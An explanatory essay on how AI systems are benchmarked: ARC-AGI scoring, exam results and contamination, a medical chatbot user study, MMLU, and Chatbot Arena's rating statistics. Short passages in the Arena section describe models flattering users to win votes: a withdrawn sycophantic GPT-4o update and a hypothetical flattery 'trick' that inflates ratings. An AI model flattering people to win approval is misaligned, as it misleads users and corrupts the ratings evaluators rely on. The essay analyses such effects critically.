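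*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another high-scoring entry, which reached 87% on the public leaderboard. The entry compresses an open language model to fit on four graphics chips. Several copies of the model write programs for a puzzle and test them, and another copy inspects and revises the results. Chollet recommended a similar method in 2019, generating candidate programs from the examples and keeping the best.

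### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and has a few actions, but gets no instructions and has to discover the goal. The Foundation designed the 110 private games to differ from the 25 public ones. To check that two games were different enough, its designers tested whether a single program could solve both while being at most half as long as two separate programs.

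The score finally includes a kind of efficiency. For each level a model completes, it is

(human actions / model's actions)²

where the human figure comes from a middling performance among people playing for the first time. A model that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 gets 1% for that level. Later levels count for more, and the Foundation stops a model that has used five times the human number. A model that finished every level just within that limit would score only about 4%, so a very low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model solved almost nothing.

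At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the next models from OpenAI and Anthropic also scored below 1%. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, which The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called scandalous, given how well the model did at mathematics and coding.

OpenAI was puzzled too, since the same model had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-open problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) blamed the test software, because the official set-up did not keep the model's earlier reasoning. When OpenAI let it keep that reasoning and condense long histories, the model completed all six levels of a game in which no model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

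The Foundation now publishes results for both set-ups. In the standard one, a model carries only its own written notes from one move to the next. With a "provider adapter", it also carries its hidden reasoning. The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and the December ones from Faisal.

| 2026 | Model | Standard | Provider adapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
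| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

GPT-6 Astra's standard run cost $26,000, and its run with the adapter cost $19,000. It used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. In the standard set-up, more reasoning lowered the cost because the model finished the games in fewer moves. Tufa Labs won the separate prize competition, which limited hardware, with a score of 72.56%.

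The gap between the columns makes it hard to say what the early scores measured. The Foundation had argued that models could perceive the games well enough. Its evidence was that Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game rose from 0% to 97.1% when researchers at Duke University gave it purpose-built software. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without that software. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues instead that perception, rather than planning, determines ARC-AGI-3 scores. OpenAI's result suggests that memory also had a large effect. Even a person who planned well would do badly at these games if she forgot her reasoning after every move.

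### Did preparation and computing buy the scores?

Hackett thinks developers raised ARC scores much as they had raised skill at chess, without a matching gain in intelligence. The ARChitects built a system that could do little except solve ARC puzzles and that discarded whatever it learned from each one. NVARC added more synthetic data, so he concludes that by Chollet's definition its system was probably less intelligent than the 2024 winner. He attributes o3's score to brute force. In 2024 and 2025 the prize rewarded the number of puzzles solved and considered efficiency only indirectly, through limits on hardware.

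The comparison between the two winners is doubtful. NVARC's puzzles were harder, and Chollet's formula gives more credit for harder generalisation, so we can't tell which system was more efficient without quantities nobody has. But Hackett's general point about synthetic data is right, because Chollet wanted a test for which developers could not generate practice material, and the winning teams generated it in bulk.

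The Foundation largely agrees about the data. Its report on ARC-AGI-3 explains how a company can have a model invent puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. The Foundation believes something like this happened with both earlier versions, intentionally or not. As evidence, it quotes Gemini 3 Deep Think referring to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" while solving a puzzle. The prompt contained only numbers and did not mention ARC, so the model must have known ARC's colour code from its training.

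The Foundation still calls o3 "a genuine breakthrough". ARC Prize (2025) says that ARC-AGI "pinpointed" the arrival of AI reasoning systems in 2024. Models had grown for five years without making much progress on the puzzles, then improved suddenly when developers trained them to reason at length. The following year, reasoning models became good enough at programming for companies to sell them as coding agents. This gives ARC-AGI some of the evidence of validity that Chollet lacked in 2019, although it comes from one episode, which the Foundation picked out afterwards.

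The Foundation has the better argument about o3. The model's score depended on an enormous amount of computing, but other language models could not have matched it just by using more computing, since those without long reasoning still do badly. Brute force in the chess sense, trying one combination of operations after another, won in 2020 with a score of only 20%.

Some later systems also scored well very cheaply. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small model, trained from scratch in an hour and a half, that scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1's public puzzles. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger solved 13% of ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles without a neural network, at $0.000035 per puzzle. Public puzzles are easier to prepare for than private ones, but a respectable score clearly doesn't require heavy computing.

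These systems are cheap partly because people supplied some of the knowledge they use. Case and Danger wrote pattern-matchers for core knowledge into their program, and Vakde notes that every concept in the evaluation puzzles also appears in the training puzzles. So a low reported cost doesn't show that a system learns efficiently in Chollet's sense. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots scores against the cost per task, which makes it obvious when a developer has paid heavily for a few extra points. But that cost covers only the test run. It leaves out earlier training on, say, a million synthetic puzzles, which would raise *P* and lower *G* in Chollet's formula.

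### What follows from the definition

Chollet defined intelligence as efficient learning, but he still had to infer it from a score. A system that learns efficiently should do well on unfamiliar puzzles, so it should score high on ARC. A high score is evidence of intelligence in his sense only if the puzzles really are unfamiliar to the system.

The Tiny Recursive Model, whose paper won a best-paper prize in 2025, is a good counterexample. This network has only seven million parameters (adjustable numbers), thousands of times fewer than a typical language model. According to Chollet and colleagues, it scores 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, but it can't hold a conversation or write a program. The same 45% would be much better evidence of an ability to learn if it came from a general-purpose model that nobody had prepared for ARC, just as conversation would be better evidence of intelligence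 in Armstrong's rat-tracking machine than in a chatbot.

Hackett doubts that any redesign can stop developers from preparing for the test. The designers would have to reveal nothing about it, but then developers couldn't build a system to take it. Any description that helps developers build a system also helps them guess the questions. Language models make the problem worse because they already contain much human knowledge about puzzles.

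The Foundation responds by testing models that developers built for other purposes. Its official ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard excludes software written for the games, and the private games differ from the public ones. This is an improvement, but it depends on what companies put into their training data, which outsiders can't easily check. The Foundation promises to discount deliberate preparation only "to the extent possible".

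The new score also covers only one part of Chollet's definition. It is a count of moves, so it leaves out the practice a model had before the test and the reasoning it does between moves. GPT-6 Astra's results show that it can work out an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than most people, but not that it needed less experience than a person to gain that ability.

The definition is also open to doubt. Chollet offers it as a guide for research and doesn't claim that it is the "one true" definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of it. On that view, an ARC score is an indicator of efficient learning, which is itself only an indicator of intelligence. Hackett thinks that an intelligent being must have goals of its own, so no system trained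 to satisfy an examiner can qualify. That would rule out any test that developers can train for, even one much better than ARC.

A definition separate from the test was still useful. The contractors in Texarkana could say that a higher test score was by definition what they had agreed to deliver. Nobody can defend NVARC's 24% that way, because Chollet's definition sets other conditions that a high-scoring system must meet, and critics can check whether it meets them.

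The Foundation doesn't treat a perfect score as proof of general intelligence. It says its tests measure the remaining gap between AI and people, and that it will replace them as the gap changes. It plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas.

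## Human professional exams given to language models

The exams that license doctors and lawyers mostly test what people learn through schooling, unlike ARC-AGI's puzzles, which require none. Language models have been passing these exams since about 2023. In March of that year, OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated American bar exam, the licensing exam for lawyers, scoring in about the top 10% of test takers.

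The researcher Eric Martínez pointed out in 2024 that this ranking compared GPT-4 with people who sit the exam in February, many of whom failed it the previous July. He put GPT-4 below the 69th percentile of a July group, and at about the 48th percentile of the people who pass (the 15th on the essays). By his estimate GPT-4 scored about as well as an average new lawyer, but that doesn't show whether it could do a new lawyer's job.

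### What the examiners can assume

A licensing exam asks a few hundred questions about a field that is far too large to test completely. If the questions are a fair sample, someone who answers 80% of them probably knows about 80% of the rest. But practising a profession takes more than knowledge, and the exam was never meant to be the only check. American doctors spend years treating patients under supervision, and most states require a law degree before the bar exam. Examiners can also assume abilities that nearly every adult has, such as asking a frightened person what happened, noticing that an answer doesn't fit, or remembering what a client said last week.

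For a human candidate, the score is one piece of evidence among several, but a model can get the same score without any of the other evidence. Even if the model's knowledge is real and nobody cheated, its pass does not imply what a medical graduate's pass does.

A medical exam question also leaves out part of a doctor's work, because its writer has already supplied the relevant findings and narrowed the diagnosis to a few options. Succi, a researcher interviewed by TechTarget, wanted to test chatbots on those steps, so his team gave them a patient's details in stages. The chatbots had to list possible diagnoses themselves and choose laboratory tests before seeing the results.

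### 1,298 people and three chatbots

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help ordinary people decide what to do about symptoms. Bean and colleagues collected data from 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. They released a preprint in April 2025, and Nature Medicine published the study in February 2026.

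Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and revised them until all three agreed on the right response to each, on a five-point scale from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain each scenario. Participants imagined the symptoms were their own, chose a response and named the conditions they had considered.

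The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. One group used OpenAI's GPT-4o, one used Meta's Llama 3, and one used Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The control group's 47% in the table comes from heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement*.

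| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of these models | 34.5% at most | 44.2% at most |
| People without a chatbot | 47% | about 43% |

People with a chatbot were worse at naming a relevant condition than people without one, and no better at choosing what to do.

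On their own, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time, but in conversations with users they did so only about 69% of the time, probably because users left things out. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Even when the chatbot did mention a relevant condition, the user failed to name one at the end of about half of the conversations. The chatbots suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and 34% of the suggestions were right. Of the conditions that users finally named, 39% were right, so users did hardly better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random.

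The models also made mistakes. When two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The scoring may exaggerate the gap in the table's first column. An answer counted as correct if it contained at least one match, so a model that lists five possibilities has more chances than a participant, who named 1.33 conditions on average. In the second column everyone gave a single answer, and the gap is smaller (56% for the models on average, against 44% at most for their users). But the same scoring applied to the control group, who still named correct conditions more often than the chatbot users.

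Bean and colleagues compared language models' scores on medical exam questions with the results of people who used the models in ten medical scenarios. The 236 questions covered the same conditions as the scenarios and came from MedQA, a benchmark made from medical licensing exams, where the pass mark is about 60%. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right. Across the scenarios, exam scores and users' results were largely unrelated. With only ten scenarios, and as few as six exam questions for one of them, the study could easily have missed a moderate relation.

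The researchers then replaced the participants with language models playing patients. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, and their results on each scenario didn't predict how well real people would do. They were also far too uniform. In most cases, either all ten simulated patients chose the right response or all ten chose a wrong one.

Helen Salisbury, a doctor who writes for the BMJ, compares the result to drugs that work in a test tube but not in a patient (Salisbury (2026), in *AI medical chatbots*). The comparison is fair, although the study only partly reproduced a real patient's situation. Its participants were healthy people reading about common conditions, and nobody knows whether someone in real pain would describe the symptoms better or worse.

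### Newer chatbots, and where they have helped

The three models date from 2024, and current ones do much better on exams. The improvement may not help users much, since the 2024 models could already answer most of the questions correctly. A Chinese trial, *The diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration*, gave lay people either a search engine or newer models from DeepSeek, but its results don't seem to have appeared.

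In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a product for consumers' health questions. Doctors wrote 60 case descriptions for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, and the researchers varied details such as the patient's race and sex to produce 960 responses. ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than it should have in 52% of the emergencies. No members of the public took part, so poor communication with users can't explain this failure. The older models were also much worse at judging urgency than at naming conditions, even when tested on their own.

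A reply, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), attributes part of the failure to the test's question format. Accuracy rose by 6.4 percentage points when the researchers wrote messages as a patient would. This is a useful warning about artificial tests, but the reply's first scenarios differed from the original ones, so we can't simply subtract the gain from the 52%.

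Chatbots have helped people who already know some medicine. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students worked through cases of diseases such as lupus. Those with a language model ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. Medical students know which symptoms matter and can recognize an implausible suggestion, which is roughly what the British participants lacked. However, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed trials with clinicians in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* and found that a person with AI did not always beat the AI alone.

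The best evidence of a benefit to patients comes from a randomised trial at two hospitals in western China, reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). The trial included 2,069 patients and people accompanying them. Before seeing a specialist, some of them spent about three and a half minutes with a chatbot, which asked about their symptoms and wrote a report for the doctor. Their consultations averaged 3.14 minutes instead of 4.41, a fall of almost 29%, and they found it easier to communicate with the doctor.

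Doctors rated the chatbot's reports much more useful than the control reports, but the control reports contained only the patient's age and sex. The trial's main outcomes were time and ratings, not whether patients recovered. Still, the chatbot was built on a small OpenAI model, which suggests the design mattered more than a top exam score. The chatbot asked the questions, so patients didn't have to guess what was relevant, and a specialist judged its suggestions.

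A chatbot for home use could copy at least the first half of this. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) found that lay people value a model that asks for missing details, even if that delays the answer by several messages.

### Have the models seen the questions?

Contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data, is a separate problem. Professional exams are especially prone to it because students and preparation companies have put so many old questions online, often with explanations. Contamination doesn't explain the medical study's results, because Bean and colleagues wrote new scenarios that can't have been in the training data, and the models still named a relevant condition about 95% of the time.

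A developer can search its training data for the exam questions, though this misses paraphrases, and outsiders rarely have the data. Outsiders can check whether a model assigns suspiciously high probability to a question's exact wording. They can also write a parallel test, with new questions of the same kind and difficulty. If people find the two tests equally hard, but a model gets 90% on the old one and 78% on the new one, the 12-point gap is probably due to the model having seen the old questions, or very similar ones, in training.

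Researchers at Scale AI tested for contamination in GSM8K, a widely used set of primary-school arithmetic problems, in 2024. They wrote about a thousand new problems, called GSM1k, and matched them to the old ones on human solve rate and number of steps. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, and models that assigned a higher probability to the wording of the old problems tended to drop further. The leading models of the time hardly dropped. Even the models with the largest drops could solve many of the new problems, so contamination accounted for only part of their scores.

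School mathematics competitions provide a new parallel test for more recent models every year. The MathArena project tests models on each competition soon after its release. In 2025 Balunović and colleagues reported strong signs from this project that models' training data had included the 2024 edition of AIME, an American competition whose scores developers often quote. But the best models also did impressively on harder 2025 competitions that were too new to be in their training data.

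Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, recommend three protections against contamination: new questions every month, questions that software generates during the test, and secret question sets under strict control. These protections keep models from seeing the questions in advance, but MedQA would still not test how well a model talks to patients.

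### MMLU from 2020 to saturation

The best-known collection of exam questions for language models is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in September 2020. It covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. Students gathered the questions from free online sources, including practice questions for the American medical licensing exam. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25% on average. The largest version of GPT-3 scored 44%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts in each subject would score about 90%.

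GPT-4 reached 86% in March 2023. That December, Google reported that Gemini Ultra scored 90.0% with a method that sampled 32 answers to each question and 83.7% with the usual method. By the summer of 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 scored between 88% and 89%, and OpenAI's o1 passed 90% later that year.

By then MMLU could no longer separate the leading models, partly because of faulty questions. In 2024 researchers led from Edinburgh estimated that 6.5% of its questions contain an error, such as a wrong answer in the key or two correct options. That is around 900 of the test's roughly 14,000 questions, while a lead of one percentage point amounts to only 140. A perfect candidate would score somewhat below 100%, and a model that scored higher than that would probably have memorised the key.

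MMLU lasted quite well for a leading benchmark, since these often saturate within two years, according to Sarma and colleagues. The rise in scores from 44% to 88% was also informative, because GPT-4 knew far more than GPT-3. Researchers responded to saturation with harder tests, such as MMLU-Pro, which offers ten options instead of four. Harder tests distinguish between models again for a while, but they leave open how exam scores relate to performance at work.

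### A review of 445 benchmarks

Few benchmark designers try to answer that question thoroughly. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, looking for evidence of construct validity. The review makes eight recommendations, and these six correspond to problems that the experts counted:

| Recommendation | Practice among the benchmarks |
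| --- | --- |
| Define what the benchmark measures | 78% gave a definition, but nearly half of the definitions were contested |
| Measure only that | 21% required a format such as JSON, which can itself cause errors |
| Choose representative tasks | 27% took at least some tasks from whatever data were easy to get |
| Admit the limits of reused material | 38% reused earlier benchmarks or human exams |
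| Compare models statistically | 16% gave margins of error or used statistical tests |
| Explain why the benchmark is valid | 53% offered some evidence |

The remaining recommendations are to check for contamination and analyse models' errors. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

The review uses AIME, a mathematics competition, to explain why human exams can be unrepresentative. Candidates may not use calculators, so the organisers choose numbers that work out neatly. A human who solves the problems could also solve them with messier numbers and a calculator, but a model's success on neat numbers doesn't show that it can handle messy ones.

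The percentages are rough, because agreement was only moderate when two experts coded the same papers (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies published without peer review, including some of the most influential. A benchmark can also be useful without meeting every recommendation. Bean and colleagues think contamination has probably raised scores on GSM8K, but they still judge it generally valid as a test of primary-school mathematics. They are more doubtful about it as a test of logical reasoning.

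### Scores that rise together

Each of these tests has its own faults, but models that improve on one usually improve on the others. Tests of law, arithmetic and reading rank models in much the same order, which would be strange if the scores were mostly products of leaked questions and odd formats. Psychologists have argued this way about people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the rest, and inferred a general ability.

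*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) has the most thorough recent data, covering 53 models and 56 benchmarks. A test labelled "reasoning" and one labelled "knowledge" ranked the models about as similarly as two reasoning tests did. A single ability score for each model predicted its answers on both kinds of test almost as well as two separate scores did. Desai and colleagues count this against the benchmarks, because they think tests with different names ought to measure different things. But an improvement in a general ability would produce the same results, and they acknowledge that their analysis doesn't account for one.

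Part of the agreement has more mundane causes. Benchmarks with the same answer format ranked models similarly even when they were meant to measure different things, and format predicted the similarity between two benchmarks better than subject did. The models also ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters, and such a wide range produces high correlations, much as the gap between rich and poor countries helps GDP track welfare closely. Correlations across the whole range are little help in judging which of two leading models is better. A developer that trains on old exam questions has probably collected them for many exams, which would raise all those scores together.

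Leaked questions can't explain all of the models' gains, though. The leading models kept their scores on GSM1k, a newly written counterpart to the GSM8k math test, and no training data contained a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture before GPT-5.6 Sol found one. These results are hard to explain without a real and fairly broad improvement.

The argument is much weaker for safety. Benchmarks meant to measure the same safety concept, such as bias, often ranked models quite differently, and some seem to measure ability instead. In one question from BBQ, a popular bias test, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model might pick John, but so might one that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy scores correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests.

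Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, doubt that even ability scores agree so well. They show that models with higher ARC-AGI scores don't always do better on LMArena, a site where users vote for the answer they prefer. Their evidence is a few charts, and users' preferences depend on style as well as ability. The finding is therefore a weak objection to a general factor, though a better one to assuming that such a factor determines how useful a model will be.

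How far the common improvement extends depends on which tests the comparison included. Desai and colleagues left out every benchmark that requires more than one exchange with the model, to reduce computation, but people in the medical study often needed several exchanges just to describe their symptoms.

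## Ranking models by one number, in Chatbot Arena and composite indices

If models that do well on one test usually do well on others, a single number might be enough to rank them. There are two main ways to get one. A website can ask visitors to vote for the better of two models' answers to the same question and turn the votes into ratings, or researchers can combine many benchmark scores into an index.

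### From votes to ratings

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now called Arena, began in 2023 as a research project at UC Berkeley. A visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after that don't affect the ranking.

Ranking models by the share of votes they win would be unfair, because a model that mostly met weak opponents would come out too high. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives each model a strength π, and the chance that model *i* beats model *j* is

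P(*i* beats *j*) = π*ᵢ* / (π*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ*)

Suppose model A wins 200 of its 300 votes against model B, and B wins 200 of its 300 against model C. Strengths of 4, 2 and 1 fit these results exactly, since 4/6 and 2/3 are both 67%. They also predict that A would win 80% of its votes against C, even though there are no votes comparing the two. Real votes never fit exactly, so Arena's software calculates the strengths that make the actual votes most probable.

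Arena publishes the strengths on a scale like the one used for chess ratings, where doubling a model's strength adds 120 points. A model with a lead of 100 points should win 64% of the votes. A model with a lead of 10 points should win only 51.4%, though 10 points can move a model several places on the leaderboard. People often call these numbers Elo ratings, after the chess system. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) explains that Elo gives more weight to recent games, because chess players improve or decline, while Arena assumes that a model stays the same.

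Rating each model with a single number is a simplification. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.8 million votes and found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the ratings implied. Near-copies give nearly the same answer, so voters judge them on the few details that differ. Correcting for this barely changes the order of the leaderboard, but a company that uses the ratings to compare its new version with its old one will underestimate the difference.

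### Meta's 27 private models

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and announced that an "experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on the Arena (Willison, 2025). The version people could download was a different model. Arena's operators responded that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The downloadable version ranked 32nd a week later, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

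Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, reported that Meta had tested 27 variants on the Arena under code names before the release. They identified the variants by sampling battles between January and March and asking the anonymous models which company made them, a method that can occasionally misattribute a model. They also found 10 private variants from Google in the same period and none from academic labs. A company could see its private results before choosing which model to release, and the other scores stayed secret.

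The paper discloses that many of its authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. To find out what a company could gain, they submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, with four rival models in between. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

Arena replied that the identical models' scores were within each other's margins of error, so the difference was ordinary noise. This is correct, since with margins of about 20 points on each score, two identical models will differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. But a company that is allowed to publish the higher score and hide the lower one benefits from the noise, and testing more variants increases the benefit.

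### The best of 27

A model's rating is uncertain because it depends on a limited number of votes. Against evenly matched opponents, and ignoring ties, the standard deviation of the error is about 347 / √*n* points, where *n* is the number of votes. With 1,200 votes, that is about 10 points.

If 27 variants are all equally good, their scores still differ by luck. If the errors follow a normal curve, the highest of the 27 scores lies on average 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so the company's top-scoring variant is expected to score about 20 points too high. This expected error grows slowly with the number of variants, from about 6 points with two variants to about 15 with 10 and about 25 with 100.

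The two sides disagreed about the size of this effect. Singh and colleagues reported simulated gains of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena objected that the simulated gain depended on a variance the researchers had chosen arbitrarily, and put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The formula above supports Arena's estimate. With 3,000 votes, the error has a standard deviation of about 6 points, so the best of 50 variants would score about 14 points too high.

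Arena also argued that the excess disappears as visitors cast new votes, because the new votes were not used to select the model. If the winner of the 27 got its score from 1,200 votes and then receives 2,000 more, its expected excess falls from 20 points to 7.5. But newspapers report a new model's rank in the week of its release.

Selection isn't only luck, of course. Variants usually differ in quality, and then testing many of them is a sensible way to find a good one. If true quality among the variants is normally distributed with mean *μ* and standard deviation *τ*, and the error has standard deviation *σ*, the expected true quality of a variant with score *s* is

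*μ* + [*τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²)] × (*s* − *μ*)

The fraction in brackets is the part of a variant's lead over the average that one should believe. Here is what it implies for the best of 27 when the error is 10 points:

| Spread of true quality (*τ*) | Best score, above average | Real advantage | Luck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 10 | 28 | 14 | 14 |
| 20 | 45 | 36 | 9 |

The second row supports Arena's claim that private testing helps companies find their best models, since the company releases a model 14 points better than its average variant. But the score it advertises is also 14 points too high. A competitor that submitted a single model gets neither the better model nor the inflated score.

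### When more selection makes things worse

In the formula, a higher score always means a higher expected quality, so this kind of noise, which causes the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, makes selection less effective but never harmful. This assumes the errors follow a normal curve, on which very large errors almost never happen. If the errors have a heavy tail, huge errors are still rare but much more common, and an extraordinary score is more likely to come from a huge error than from extraordinary quality.

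For example, suppose quality and ordinary noise each have a standard deviation of 10 points, but one variant in 1,000 also uses a trick, such as flattering the voter, that adds 100 points to its score. The table shows the winner's expected true quality compared with an average variant. In the last column, the trick also lowers true quality by 30 points.

| Variants tested | Harmless trick | Harmful trick |
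| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | +11 | +10 |
| 27 | +14 | +13 |
| 100 | +16 | +13 |
| 1,000 | +10 | −9 |

Testing 100 variants instead of 10 helps, because the trick probably won't turn up. Among 1,000 variants, there is a 63% chance that at least one has the trick, and that one will almost certainly win. If the trick is harmful, the company would then do better on average by picking a variant at random. This example has only one trick. With a truly heavy tail, there are always rarer and larger errors to find, and as the company tests more variants, the winner's expected quality falls back to the average even if all the tricks are harmless.

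Training a model on people's ratings is a much longer search of the same kind as testing 1,000 variants on the Arena, which nobody does by hand. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users excessively. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the people who tried the update before its release had seemed to like it.

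New votes correct for luck, which doesn't repeat, but not for flattery, which new visitors will like as much as the old ones did. They probably wouldn't have corrected the experimental Maverick's rank either, since a fall to 32nd place is far more than one would expect from noise. Voters really did prefer the experimental model, but Meta released a different one.

### Learning what voters ask

Visitors write the Arena's questions, so nobody can leak them in advance the way they could leak a fixed exam. But Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the questions in their December 2024 sample came up again word for word in January 2025, or about 9% counting near-copies. A company that sees many of this month's questions therefore knows something about next month's.

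Companies that run their own models see every question the Arena sends them. By the paper's estimate, OpenAI received 20.4% of the Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) together received 29.7%. On some days a single Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of battles, compared with a maximum of 3.3% for the startup Reka. Private variants also bring in more data. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of the questions rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

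Singh and colleagues tested how useful such data are by training three copies of a small model that differed only in how much of their training data came from the Arena. They used GPT-4o to judge each copy's answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena visitors.

| Share of Arena data in training | Wins on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- |
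| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper describes the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% as a gain of 112%. Arena objected that ArenaHard, which has fixed questions and no human voters, isn't the Arena. That is a fair reason not to quote the 112% as a gain in Arena rating, but the two usually produce very similar rankings, so the data would probably help on the Arena too. It is harder to tell whether the model only learned to write answers that the judge rates highly. Its score on MMLU, the collection of exam questions, didn't improve, but practice at conversation probably wouldn't teach a model more law or chemistry anyway.

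### What Arena changed

The table compares the paper's five main recommendations with the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), as of April 2026.

| Recommendation | Arena's rule |
| --- | --- |
| Publish the score of every variant, with no retractions | Companies receive private results, and only public models appear on the leaderboard |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Companies may test several, as far as capacity allows |
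| Retire the same share of open and proprietary models | No such rule |
| Choose pairs of models so as to reduce uncertainty fastest | Mostly equal chances, but new and leading models may appear more often |
| List every model that has been retired | Arena keeps a public list |

Arena has made other changes related to the same problems. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that since July 2025 the calculation has given less weight to battles between models that appear often. Since September 2025, models tested privately have carried the label "preliminary" until enough people have voted on them after release. A company that wants a score for a model just before release must also confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical, which would have ruled out what Meta did with Maverick.

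These rules deal with luck and swapped models, but a company can still test 27 variants and disclose only one. The label helps readers who notice it, though Arena could have removed the excess immediately by discarding votes cast before the release.

### Correcting for style

Voters can also prefer an answer for its looks. Arena's operators suspected this in 2024, when the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked surprisingly high and Anthropic's Claude models surprisingly low. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the Bradley-Terry calculation:

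log-odds that A beats B = *β*_A − *β*_B + *γ*₁*z*₁ + *γ*₂*z*₂ + …

Each *β* is the logarithm of a model's strength. Each *z* is a difference in style between the two answers, and each *γ* measures how much voters care about that difference. For length, *z* is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum (before a final rescaling), so 20 extra words change *z* a lot when the other answer has 20 words and very little when it has 500. The other style features were headings, bold type and lists.

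The calculation estimates the *γ*s and the strengths together from the votes, so votes that the length of a model's answers alone would explain don't raise its estimated strength. Length affected the votes far more than formatting did. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1 rose.

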